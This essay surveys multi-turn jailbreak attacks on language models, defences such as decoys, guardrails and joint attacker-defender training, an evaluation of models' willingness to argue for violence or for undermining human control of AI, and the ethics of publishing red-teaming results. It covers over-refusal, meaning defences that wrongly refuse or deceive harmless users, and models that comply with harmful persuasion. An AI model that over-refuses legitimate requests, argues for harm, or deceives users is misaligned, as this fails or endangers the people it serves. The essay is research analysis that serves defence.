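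With the new defence, multi-turn attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on GPT-5, 2.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% on DeepSeek-V3. Li, Liu and colleagues report that this reduced the success rate by an average of 69% relative to five other defences. However, the best of those five on each model had rates of 3.0%, 2.8% and 6.8%, so the new defence was clearly better than the best alternative only on GPT-5. The attacks came from a fixed dataset, so no attacker could notice a decoy and try something else.

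This protection makes the system worse for legitimate users. On a mixture of attacks and harmless requests, the system caught 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless requests. If one request in 100 were hostile, it would flag about nine innocent ones for every attack it caught. An innocent user who receives a decoy may be worse off than one who receives a refusal, because they may not realise that the answer is deliberately useless. The average quality score of ordinary answers also fell, from 8.43 to 7.82 with GPT-5 and from 9.31 to 7.71 with DeepSeek-V3, and the system handled about 20% fewer requests per second. Li, Liu and colleagues regard the delay as part of the defence because it slows attackers, but it also slows legitimate users.

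A defender can limit what it reveals to an attacker without deceiving anyone. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that approve or reject the actions of an AI agent with software tools. Suppose a user asks such an agent to adjust a rent payment to match the landlord's notice, and an attacker has added a new bank account to the notice. If the guardrail rejects the payment without explanation, the agent gives up and the rent stays wrong. If it explains the rule it applied, the attacker may learn what evidence to fake. The guardrail in *FORK* instead learns to refer the agent back to the user's request, which covered the amount but not the recipient.

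In one comparison, attackers succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guardrail gave no explanations and 39.3% of the time when its explanations followed hand-written rules. With FORK's learned explanations, the rate was 31.1%, about the same as with no explanations, and agents completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks while under attack.

Another way to deny an attacker information is to end the exchange. The defender in *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) carries a risk score from turn to turn, and once it has refused a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. It reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, one of the attacks used to test TRACE, from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama 3 8B. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 2.8 percentage points on each model, but the test of harmless requests used single prompts, so it couldn't measure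 the effect of the permanent refusal. If the defender wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would end early.

The defender in *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a goal-directed dialogue agent. An attacker already knows, say, which division of a company someone works in and tries to find out their team. The defender has to work out what the attacker knows, keep their trust, and leave them confident in a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro managed this in 34% of the harder scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 27%, even when instructed to reason about the attacker's beliefs. The much smaller Qwen3-14B managed 13%. When Xiao and colleagues trained it with a reward only for correctly guessing what the attacker knew, its success rate rose to 41%. With an added reward for fooling the attacker, it did 8 points better than Gemini, although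 they tested on only about 75 scenarios.

This defence is also dual-use. The training teaches a model to gain someone's trust and leave them with a false belief, skills that a fraudster also needs. Xiao and colleagues assume that the other party is always hostile and treat detecting hostile users as a separate problem. Without reliable detection, the defender would deceive innocent people too.

### Training attacker and defender together

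A developer can train the defender against an attacker beforehand instead of simulating one during each conversation. In joint training, an attacking model learns to obtain harmful answers while the defender learns to withhold them, so the attacks change as the defender improves. Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, is an early example.

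Joint training has the same problem as the Purple Agent's game, because a defender rewarded only for safety can learn to refuse everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, therefore mixes harmful and harmless requests. The defender's reward for a harmful request is 1 − A, where A measures how far the attack succeeded. Its reward for a harmless request is H, which measures how helpful the answer is.

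*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) goes further by also rewarding the attacker when it makes the defender refuse a harmless request. Attackers tend to settle on a few successful tricks, so the method sorts attacks into 120 types and rewards the attacker for covering neglected ones. Defenders tend to forget how to handle old attacks, so training keeps returning to earlier ones that still seem dangerous. The choice of which attacks to repeat allows for uncertainty, and a single lucky refusal doesn't remove an attack from the pool.

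The table compares results on Qwen2.5 7B. Both measures come from WildJailbreak, a benchmark with disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. The Microsoft study started from a higher attack success rate, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

| Training | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless requests answered before | Harmless requests answered after |
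|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, smaller attacker | 85.9% | 31.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Microsoft, larger attacker | 85.9% | 21.2% | 99.2% | 88.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 70.1% | 44.2% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% | 19.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| DACE | 70.1% | 6.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

In the Microsoft study, training against a larger attacker made the defender safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. A defender gains little from training against a weak attacker, because it quickly learns to deflect the attacks and then has few failures to learn from. DACE avoided this trade-off on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99.2% to 96.0%. The judge that scored the DACE results had also supplied the training reward, but DACE kept its lead over MAGIC when Yu and colleagues used two other judges.

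*MAGIC* (2026) also proves that if training reaches an equilibrium, every reply the defender might give is safe. Earlier work had guaranteed only that replies would be safe on average. But Yu and colleagues point out that real training tends to get stuck before it reaches such an equilibrium, and MAGIC's own result of 19.8% shows that some replies were still unsafe.

The improvement is much smaller for multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming, which could try ten strategies for each harmful request, succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original Qwen model. Self-RedTeam reduced this to 89.9%, MAGIC to 85.4% and DACE to 79.1%. DACE trains only on single messages, so Yu and colleagues regard any improvement here as a sign that its training carries over to longer conversations. THRD, which requires no training, kept X-Teaming's success rate far lower on the same model, and TRACE did the same on another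 model. The set-ups differed, but the size of the gap suggests that a defender needs to take the whole conversation into account, even if it is well trained on single messages.

FORK shows that joint training can work over several turns. Its attacker reads every rejection message and adjusts its next attempt. Both sides improve by revising written guidelines, without changing the models' weights. Each new version of the guardrail faces a mixture of past and present attackers, so it doesn't reopen old weaknesses. Man and colleagues also include separate harmless tasks in the training, for the same reason as the Microsoft researchers. On 677 new scenarios with an adaptive attacker, the guardrail reduced average attack success from 78.4% to 14.1%, compared with 55.0% for the strongest rival defence, while agents still completed more than 85% of legitimate tasks.

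A defender may not have to learn from the distant consequences of its decisions. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) retrained a defender that decides at each turn whether to let a message through. After they adjusted its threshold, it did nearly as well with a reward for the current turn alone as with rewards from the whole remaining conversation. Long-term consequences may matter more for a defender that also chooses what to say.

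### Advantages on each side

A defender has to stop every attempt, because an attacker usually needs only one success. Even the Purple Agent's best result against a short search left the attacker with about four successes in 50 queries. An attacker can also abandon a failed conversation and start another, and a defender that tracks only the current conversation will have no record of the earlier attempt.

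*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, notes that some spread their purpose over several sessions, so a company has to link those sessions to detect it. *TwinGate* (2026) attempts this even when the company can't tell which requests come from the same person. It compares each new request with a store of earlier ones, grouped by apparent purpose instead of topic. Harmless questions on a sensitive subject may still resemble a known attack. To limit such errors, TwinGate reuses its earlier verdict when a new request is almost identical to a previous one.

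This view of all its traffic is the company's main advantage. An attacker sees only their own attempts, but a company that detects one successful attack can protect every user from similar ones. However, the company can't see what people intend, and FORK's results show how much that matters. In some scenarios, an outsider tried to divert the agent, and the guardrail could check the agent's actions against a verified copy of the user's request. In others, the user was the attacker, so the guardrail had no such standard. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and guardrail, attack success fell from 66.3% to 6.3% in the first case, but only from 54.9% to 24.5% in the second.

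Look-ahead also uses computation in every conversation, although very few are attacks. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, each lasts six turns, and the defender simulates ten possible continuations per turn. It then runs 60,000 simulations for every hostile conversation. Simulating only the most suspicious 2% of conversations would reduce this to 1,200, but the defender would miss attacks that didn't look suspicious. Ma, Xu and colleagues accept a similar compromise in THRD, which examines the model's own replies only when the other signals are worrying or contradictory, or the conversation has gone on for a long time.

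Joint training does most of this computation before release, so the released defender needs only about as much computation as usual to answer. But it can then rely only on what it learned from the attackers it trained against, while a new attacker can study it for as long as it stays in service.

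## A published test of harmful persuasion and its repeat

Attackers need multi-turn methods only if a model refuses a plain request. In 2025, many leading models would argue for violent crimes when directly asked. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), a test developed mainly at the research organisation FAR.AI. APE records whether a model tries to persuade someone of something harmful, not whether it succeeds.

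Researchers can't ethically try to talk real people into murder, and simulated people are a poor guide to how real ones change their minds. Success would also be hard to measure for the worst crimes. If a message persuaded one reader in 10,000 to commit an attack, an experiment with 1,000 participants would probably find no effect, but a campaign reaching 100,000 people would produce about ten attackers.

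### How the test works

The model under test plays the persuader, and GPT-4o plays the persuadee, a simulated user whose belief in a given statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. The persuader has three turns to argue for the statement. After each turn, another copy of GPT-4o reads the conversation and judges whether the persuader's latest message attempted persuasion. A smaller model checks for explicit refusals.

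Some replies neither attempt persuasion nor refuse. One model, told to argue for a crime against children, instead discussed how people could learn to recognise it. The researchers chose three-turn conversations because longer ones tend to drift off the subject, but their main results use only the persuader's first message.

The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. The categories are harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control of AI, and extreme harm. Extreme harm covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors, and torture.

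Three researchers labelled a sample of messages to check the judge. The judge's labels matched their majority label 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on extreme topics. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.66 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge is probably more accurate on ordinary conversations, because the sample left out refusals, which are easy to label, and deliberately included unusual cases.

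Kowal and colleagues also had five models judge the same GPT-4o conversations on extreme topics. The judges' estimates of how often GPT-4o attempted persuasion ranged from 56% to 65%, or from 57% to 74% when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the persuadee. The choice of judge could therefore explain a ten-point gap between two tested models, but not a gap between nearly 0% and 90%.

### The first results

Every model argued for the harmless statements. The table shows three models' results on the other categories from *APE*, a version of the test in Inspect Evals, AISI's public library. The *APE* results, from March 2026, closely match the original ones.

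| Category | Example of a statement | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial opinion | Vaccination should be a personal choice | 99% | 96% | 61% |
| Conspiracy theory | Corporations orchestrate Ebola outbreaks | 100% | 79% | 13% |
| Undermining control | You should give the AI full access to a system | 98% | 93% | 20% |
| Extreme harm | You should abduct people for ransom | 10% | 3% | 0% |

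Other models did much worse on extreme topics. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases and GPT-4o in 59%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted it in most cases. Claude Opus 4 was larger and more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so greater capability did not guarantee more refusals.

GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same extreme acts. OpenAI had apparently trained it to refuse to help someone commit a crime, but not to refuse to persuade someone to commit one. Further training designed to remove its safeguards raised its attempt rate to between 93% and 100% on each of the five extreme subjects.

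### The repeat in February 2026

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table compares three of these with earlier models on extreme topics:

| Company | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 59%, GPT-4.1 10%, o4-mini 0% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 about 30%, Claude Sonnet 4 3% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
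| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% |

Gemini 3 Pro complied even though the researchers did not try to get around its safeguards. Of the 12 models in the 2025 study, only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had been more compliant. Gemini 3 Flash attempted persuasion much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instruction, one describing the conversation as research and one urging the model to try its hardest, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion on 75% of extreme topics.

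How much the model was set to reason before replying made a larger difference. Gemini 3 Pro's 90% rate, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, comes from the low setting. On the high setting, its rate was about 25%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings.

The improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic was mostly limited to extreme topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control. OpenAI's older o4-mini had not tried to persuade on 87% of the conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1's successor, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote such theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues.

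Google had noticed part of the problem before releasing Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it was instructed only to help a user decide. But Google's threshold for harmful manipulation depends on how effective the manipulation is. In a study of 610 people, Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it stayed below the threshold.

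Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated effects roughly doubled on average, and they think the new model was probably more effective. The study can't settle this because its margins of error were wide enough to allow for a large increase or none.

Outside testers had also given an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, and found few overtly harmful answers. This result may differ from the 90% attempt rate because the testers asked for different things. Tests of GPT-4o had shown that a model can refuse every request for help with a crime and still encourage others to commit it.

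### Models released since

Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of APE on models released after February 2026. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) provides the closest evidence, reporting nine other persuasion tests on 15 models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game that required tricking someone into saying a secret word, and nearly every game that required conning someone out of money.

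In another test, the models were asked to write misleading evidence for false claims. Claude Fable 5.1 openly declined or corrected the claim in 84% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64%, but when it did argue for a false claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. It may have agreed to argue mainly for the more plausible claims, which would exaggerate its skill. Still, its low willingness clearly did not come from a lack of ability, and someone who removed its safeguards could have a very effective persuader.

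Dementaviciute and colleagues did not include a Gemini model, so their results can't show whether Google fixed the problem. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google published only a short summary of its safety tests for that model. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, has since tested 11 chatbots for a related risk. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) explains that the foundation's benchmark tests what happens when a user brings a grievance to a chatbot, whereas in APE an operator tells the model what to argue.

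### Whether publication led to repairs

Kowal and colleagues shared an early version of their results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2025, they reported that on some extreme topics, the latest Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had rates near zero. Their public announcement, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), adds that Google "quickly started work to solve this for future models".

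FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), goes further and says the organisation's work led OpenAI and Google to implement fixes. But it groups APE with a separate project in which FAR.AI attacked GPT-5's safeguards for OpenAI, so it is unclear which work led to which fix. Both accounts come from the testers, who have an interest in showing that their work had an effect. None of the three companies appears to have confirmed publicly that it changed a model because of APE.

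Reporting the failure may have prompted the repair, but other explanations also fit the sequence of events. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both released before the paper first appeared in June 2025, already refused all or nearly all requests to persuade people on extreme topics. The two companies evidently knew how to train a model to refuse such requests, and might have done so for their next models without the paper.

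All three companies also had rules against this behaviour before the test existed. Google's guidelines for Gemini, for example, ban output that incites violence. In 2025, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework that September.

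Gemini's improvement may have been partly luck. Its attempt rate rose and fell sharply from one release to the next, with no overall trend. The researchers alerted Google after an especially bad version in May 2025. When a rate fluctuates this much, a lower result will often follow an unusually high one even if nobody intervenes.

The dates also give little evidence about whether the research led to the improvement. Google released the improved version on 17 June 2025, the same month the paper first appeared, and the researchers tested it on 4 August. Even if their work did lead to the improvement, Google may have been responding to the private warning rather than the publication.

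Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest evidence that publishing test results does not reliably lead to a fix. Google knew about the results, had reportedly started work on the problem and had just adopted a formal threshold for manipulation. It then released a model that, on its low reasoning setting, was far more compliant than the one before. Google may have fixed the older model in a way that did not carry over to the new one.

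Three companies are too few to average out such differences. If each company's next model were equally likely to get better or worse for unrelated reasons, there would be a 50% chance that at least two of the three would improve.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A statement from the developer would be the most direct evidence, especially if it said what the company had changed, when, and whether it had already planned the change. Outsiders could also test every version of a model as it appears. They couldn't rely on testing old versions later, because Google has already withdrawn some of the Gemini versions that Kowal and colleagues tested. A sharp fall soon after a warning, with little change in the model's other refusals, would suggest that the warning caused it.

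Researchers could create a comparison group by warning some developers a few months before others. If models improved only after their own developer had received a warning, general progress in safety training would be an unlikely explanation. But the delay would leave the other companies' users exposed for longer. Researchers could instead follow companies they did not alert, though the comparison would be rougher. The 2025 study included models from Meta and Alibaba, but the 2026 repeat did not test their successors.

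Testing a model on new statements about the same subjects could show what kind of repair a company had made. If the model refused to argue for the published statements but argued for the new ones, it would probably have learned only the test. If it refused to argue for either, the improvement would be real, but this result alone would not show why the company had made it.

Such checks are cheap, as Inspect Evals tested three models on all 600 statements, with one turn each, for about $16. Begmuratov reproduced part of the study during a five-week course in early 2026 and found that four open-weight models promoted conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. Because FAR.AI released the test, anyone can now check a company's claim that it has fixed the problem.

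### Why a willingness test is safer to publish

APE mainly shows a malicious user which models will comply. That has some value, since someone who read the February results would know to choose Gemini 3 Pro. But they could have learned this by asking each model, and Google can make the information useless by training Gemini 3 Pro to refuse.

A method that makes models more persuasive is harder to counter. If criminals had a tool like the reward model Hackenburg and colleagues trained, they could use it on models they run themselves, and no company could take it back. And the method exploits a weakness in people, who can't be retrained as quickly as a model.

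APE would be a poor tool for building a better persuader, because its judge can't reliably rate how persuasive a message is. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue with different levels of effort and asked the judge to identify the level. The judge was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with 100, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. A model trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to attempt persuasion more often, but would learn little about how to do it well.

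The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the benchmark to train a model for harmful persuasion. The code can also prompt the simulated persuadee to update its belief after each message. The researchers did not use this feature for the published results, but it could supply a training reward for changing beliefs. That reward would probably be weak, because a model that learns to convince GPT-4o may not convince people.

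Kowal and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards with a method more powerful than those already public, which they temporarily withheld. But they published examples of the harmful arguments that models wrote, including several long replies from Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can understand the attempt rates without the full text of these arguments, which, unlike the rates, remain usable after a company has fixed its model.

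## Whether to publish red-teaming results, and in how much detail

A developer can respond to APE's results by retraining its models. Researchers face a harder choice when their finding is a working method, as Dialogue Action Tokens was. Li and colleagues hoped that people would use their planner to get more out of AI, but recognised that it might also have harmful applications. They say this is why they included the attack experiment, and they call for more research into how vulnerable models are to attack through multi-turn dialogue.

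### What defenders gain

If Li and colleagues had published only the social experiment, a company could have adopted the planner for customer service without learning that the same design can train an attacker. Publishing the attack experiment also warned defenders that some common defences may miss the planner's attacks. These defences look for unnatural text in a user's message, and the planner's messages read normally.

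Defenders also need attacks to train their defences on. Hu and colleagues trained the barrier function, and Miah and colleagues trained TRACE, on conversations generated with published attack methods. Without those methods, both groups would have had to invent their own attacks first. Miah and colleagues say that even running an existing attack is expensive, because most methods need language models to plan the attack and judge the result. Small research groups therefore benefit most when others share the generated conversations.

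TRACE also worked better against the attacks it was trained on than against two unfamiliar ones. The attacks differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that defenders do better against attacks they have been able to study.

The planner itself has contributed less to defence so far, because neither TRACE nor the barrier function was trained on its conversations, and nobody has tested using it to steer a defender.

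Another argument for publishing is that attackers would find the method anyway. Li and colleagues noticed that their steered attacker had found a strategy other researchers had already described. Once they had collected the conversations, the reinforcement-learning stage of their social experiment took less than ten minutes on a single graphics processor. If a small network can find an effective strategy with so little computation, keeping it secret may not protect anyone for long. But the low computing requirements also make a published method easier to use.

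### What attackers gain

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of its categories apply to red-teaming. Specific data can be dangerous, such as a set of working prompts or the weights of a trained attacker. A general idea can be dangerous without any data, because a capable reader can work out the details. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make someone try it.

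Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which can arise even when the information is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for a good one. A table that ranks attacks by success rate helps developers decide which to fix first, but it also shortens the attacker's search. Wording can add another risk, which Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, because a vivid account can affect readers in ways that a dry one doesn't. The extremist arguments that Kowal and colleagues printed carry this risk, while a table of attempt rates hardly does.

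Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An attacker who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom lists the ways information can do harm but deliberately doesn't weigh them against its benefits, so his categories can't settle whether to publish a particular result.

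*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. The same is true for defenders, but they also need someone to develop a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

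Publishing an attack method most helps attackers of middling ability, because the most capable could have discovered it themselves and the least capable can't use it. Who falls in between depends on what researchers release. An original idea mostly helps skilled attackers who would not have thought of it, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford the computing power to train a model.

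Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against copying the practice in computer security, where people usually publish a software flaw after giving the vendor time to repair it. This works because a vendor can often write a complete repair within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

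They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases". Their argument leaves out the benefits of open science besides security, and it predates today's chatbots. A company that hosts its own model can protect every user with a single change, as the owner of a website can. But retraining a model is less reliable than fixing a line of code, as Google's experience with Gemini 3 Pro suggests.

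Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another research group would soon publish the same thing, since if every group reasons this way, all of them will publish. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This weakens the argument for publishing based on the planner's rediscovery of a strategy. The rediscovery shows that other researchers could find the strategy, but not that fraudsters would have.

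### A break-even calculation

Suppose that 80 attackers would discover a method without help and that publication would add another 20. Each carries out one equally harmful attack. If the researchers stay silent, there are 80 attacks. If they publish and the resulting fix stops a share s of all attacks, there are 100(1 − s). Publishing reduces harm only if

100(1 − s) < 80, so s must be more than 20%.

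If A attackers would find the method anyway and publication adds E more, publication reduces the number of successful attacks only if the resulting fix stops more than E/(A + E) of all attacks.

| Would find the method anyway | Added by publication | Share the fix must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | More than 5% |
| 80 | 20 | More than 20% |
| 50 | 50 | More than 50% |
| 10 | 90 | More than 90% |

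People therefore often disagree about whether to publish because they disagree about how many attackers already know the method. Someone who thinks nearly all of them do will publish even if the fix is weak, while someone who thinks the method is new to most of them will want a nearly perfect fix first.

Defenders might also have found a fix without the publication. If they would have stopped 10% of attacks anyway, 72 attacks would remain without publication, and the published fix has to stop more than 28%. The newcomers may also do less damage than the original 80. If each does half as much, publication raises the total from 80 to the equivalent of 90, and the fix has to stop just over 11%.

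Nobody knows these numbers for a real method. Li and colleagues, for example, could not have counted the people who were about to build such a planner. But the calculation shows which estimates matter, and that even a useful fix doesn't justify publication if the publicity does more harm than the fix prevents.

### When the target is a person

When a method works on people, a fix may stop only a small share of attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which most people would not want to give up. Much the same is true of trusting someone who has been kind for weeks, which romance-baiting exploits.

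The evidence is mixed for the usual reply that researchers can protect people by warning them. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked, but they addressed the exact claims people had just heard. Knowing or suspecting that they were dealing with an AI did little to protect participants in the experiments by Gressel and colleagues and by Tomaino.

Warnings can also do harm, and they are of little use to people who can't tell which messages they apply to. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that people who learn to distrust what they read may stop believing true information as well.

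Changes to platforms look more promising because they can protect people who never heard the warning. A bank can delay a large first payment to a new recipient, however convincing the messages that led to it. Suppose that a warning reaches 30% of the people whom fraudsters target and saves half of those it reaches. It then stops 15% of the frauds, which is less than the 20% needed in the example. If banks stop another 10% of the remaining frauds, the total is

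1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 23.5%,

and publication comes out slightly ahead.

This works only where the harm depends on a step that an institution can block. Fraudsters need a payment, which a bank can hold back, but a propagandist trying to change someone's opinion doesn't need anything that a bank or similar institution could withhold.

To delay payments, a bank needs to know that persuasive agents exist, how often they succeed and what they ask people to do, but not how they work. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons: the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. The weights of the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained would likewise help a fraudster far more than a bank.

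The case for publishing details is stronger for attacks on models than for methods of manipulating people, because defenders can train models on the attack itself. For manipulation methods, a measured result and a general description provide most of the benefit.

Detection software is a partial exception, since its makers may need examples of manipulative conversations. But if a detector is public, an attacker can use it to filter out the messages it would catch. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the researchers removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many such articles.

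### The staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers first argued about this at length in 2019. OpenAI had built GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews, so in February it published a paper and a small version with 124 million weights but withheld the larger ones. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights over the following months.

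In August, OpenAI said this staged release and its private sharing of the model with research partners were together a likely foundation for responsible publication. It planned to release the full model a few months later, but said evidence of misuse or a partner's findings could change the plan.

Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version of GPT-2. The scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the one with 774 million, and 6.91 for the full model, with 1.5 billion. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more willing to release the full model, which it did in November. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

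OpenAI also released a detector that recognised about 95% of the text generated by the full model. The company considered this too inaccurate to rely on alone, and acknowledged that the detector would help some people avoid detection. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, but said it couldn't be aware of every threat.

Critics thought OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was pointless. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show how easily a malicious person could do the same. One of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, while OpenAI waited much longer.

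The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the delay worked. GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. The students' copy shows that withholding weights offers little protection once others can afford to reproduce them. The delay still let OpenAI measure how each version affected readers before it released the next.

Researchers can release the details of an attack method in stages. They could publish the success rates first, then give defenders the red-teaming conversations, and release the code later or not at all.

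### What researchers have released

Recent work on goal-directed dialogue has followed no common standard, even when the risks are similar.

| Source | Released or promised | Limits or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Code and example attack conversations | A call for more research on the risk |
| Miah and colleagues | Defended model, code and training conversations | Research-only licence for the data, with harmful answers replaced |
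| King, for Google DeepMind | All materials needed to repeat its manipulation studies | None described in the announcement |

Withholding only the attack code would have added little safety, because anyone with the code for the social planner could adapt it for attack. The main decision for Li and colleagues was whether to release the planner's code at all. They could have left out the attack conversations, though, since the success rates already established the risk.

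TRACE's training data needs more care because it contains attack conversations. Miah and colleagues plan to restrict it to researchers, under a licence that states the intended uses. Safe refusals have replaced the harmful answers, so a reader gets only the attacker's questions. This does more to stop someone who wants the answers than someone who wants to learn how to ask for them.

Google DeepMind's materials are mainly useful for measurement. A malicious company could use them to find out which version of its sales agent manipulates people best, but it would have to recruit and pay participants for each comparison. Training against a simulated judge is much cheaper, but a simulated judge is a worse guide to how people react.

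Papers that try to make agents more persuasive raise the issue more directly. *MA2P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cooperating AI agents that infer what someone believes and wants, choose a persuasive strategy and write the message. The system needs no training and works with ordinary commercial models. It raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 45% to 79% on 525 test cases with a simulated listener.

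Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the system for manipulation. They avoided political persuasion and tested the system mainly on simulated listeners. They have nevertheless released the prompt design, and promise to release the code, a knowledge base of which strategies worked in which fields, and documentation on appropriate use.

With an empty knowledge base, the code and prompts raised the success rate by 21 percentage points, to 66%. The knowledge base added another 13 points. Withholding it would not help much, because a user can rebuild it by running about 500 simulated conversations, so the prompts and code are more important to control. These success rates come from simulations in which GPT-4o-mini was both listener and judge, and the gain with real people could be much smaller.

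Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, built a persuasive agent on Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Six volunteers talked to it and to GPT-5 about topics they chose. Judges found the small agent more persuasive in 43% of comparisons and GPT-5 more persuasive in 26%, with the rest tied. The paper includes the prompt templates. It warns of deceptive marketing and manipulation, and recommends that operators disclose that the agent is an AI and add strict safeguards in finance and politics.

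An honest company might follow this advice, but a fraudster has no reason to. No company can enforce it either, because the fraudster can run the model privately.

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) studied why AI-written arguments persuade people, without building a new agent. They compared arguments by three older models with comments that had changed someone's mind on r/ChangeMyView. In 83 of 100 comparisons, most crowdworkers thought GPT-3.5's argument was more likely than the human comment to change the original poster's view. The researchers warn that developers could use the findings to target particular groups, and "advise against such efforts". Their code and data are public.

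Publishing the study's findings openly is easier to defend than releasing a ready-made persuasive agent. The findings describe features of persuasive text, and someone would still have to turn them into a working agent. They also help explain how people may be influenced without noticing. The study's ethics statement does little to reduce the remaining risk. A warning in a paper may make honest readers more careful, but only the choice of what to release affects dishonest ones.

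### Options between silence and full release

Researchers can warn developers before publishing, as Kowal and colleagues did. To see what a warning adds, suppose again that 80 attackers a year would use a method without publication and 100 with it. Suppose also that the developer needs three months after learning of the method to produce a fix that stops half of the attacks.

| Choice | Attacks in the first year |
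|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 80 |
| Publish at once | 62.5 |
| Warn the developer, then publish when the fix is ready | 57.5 |
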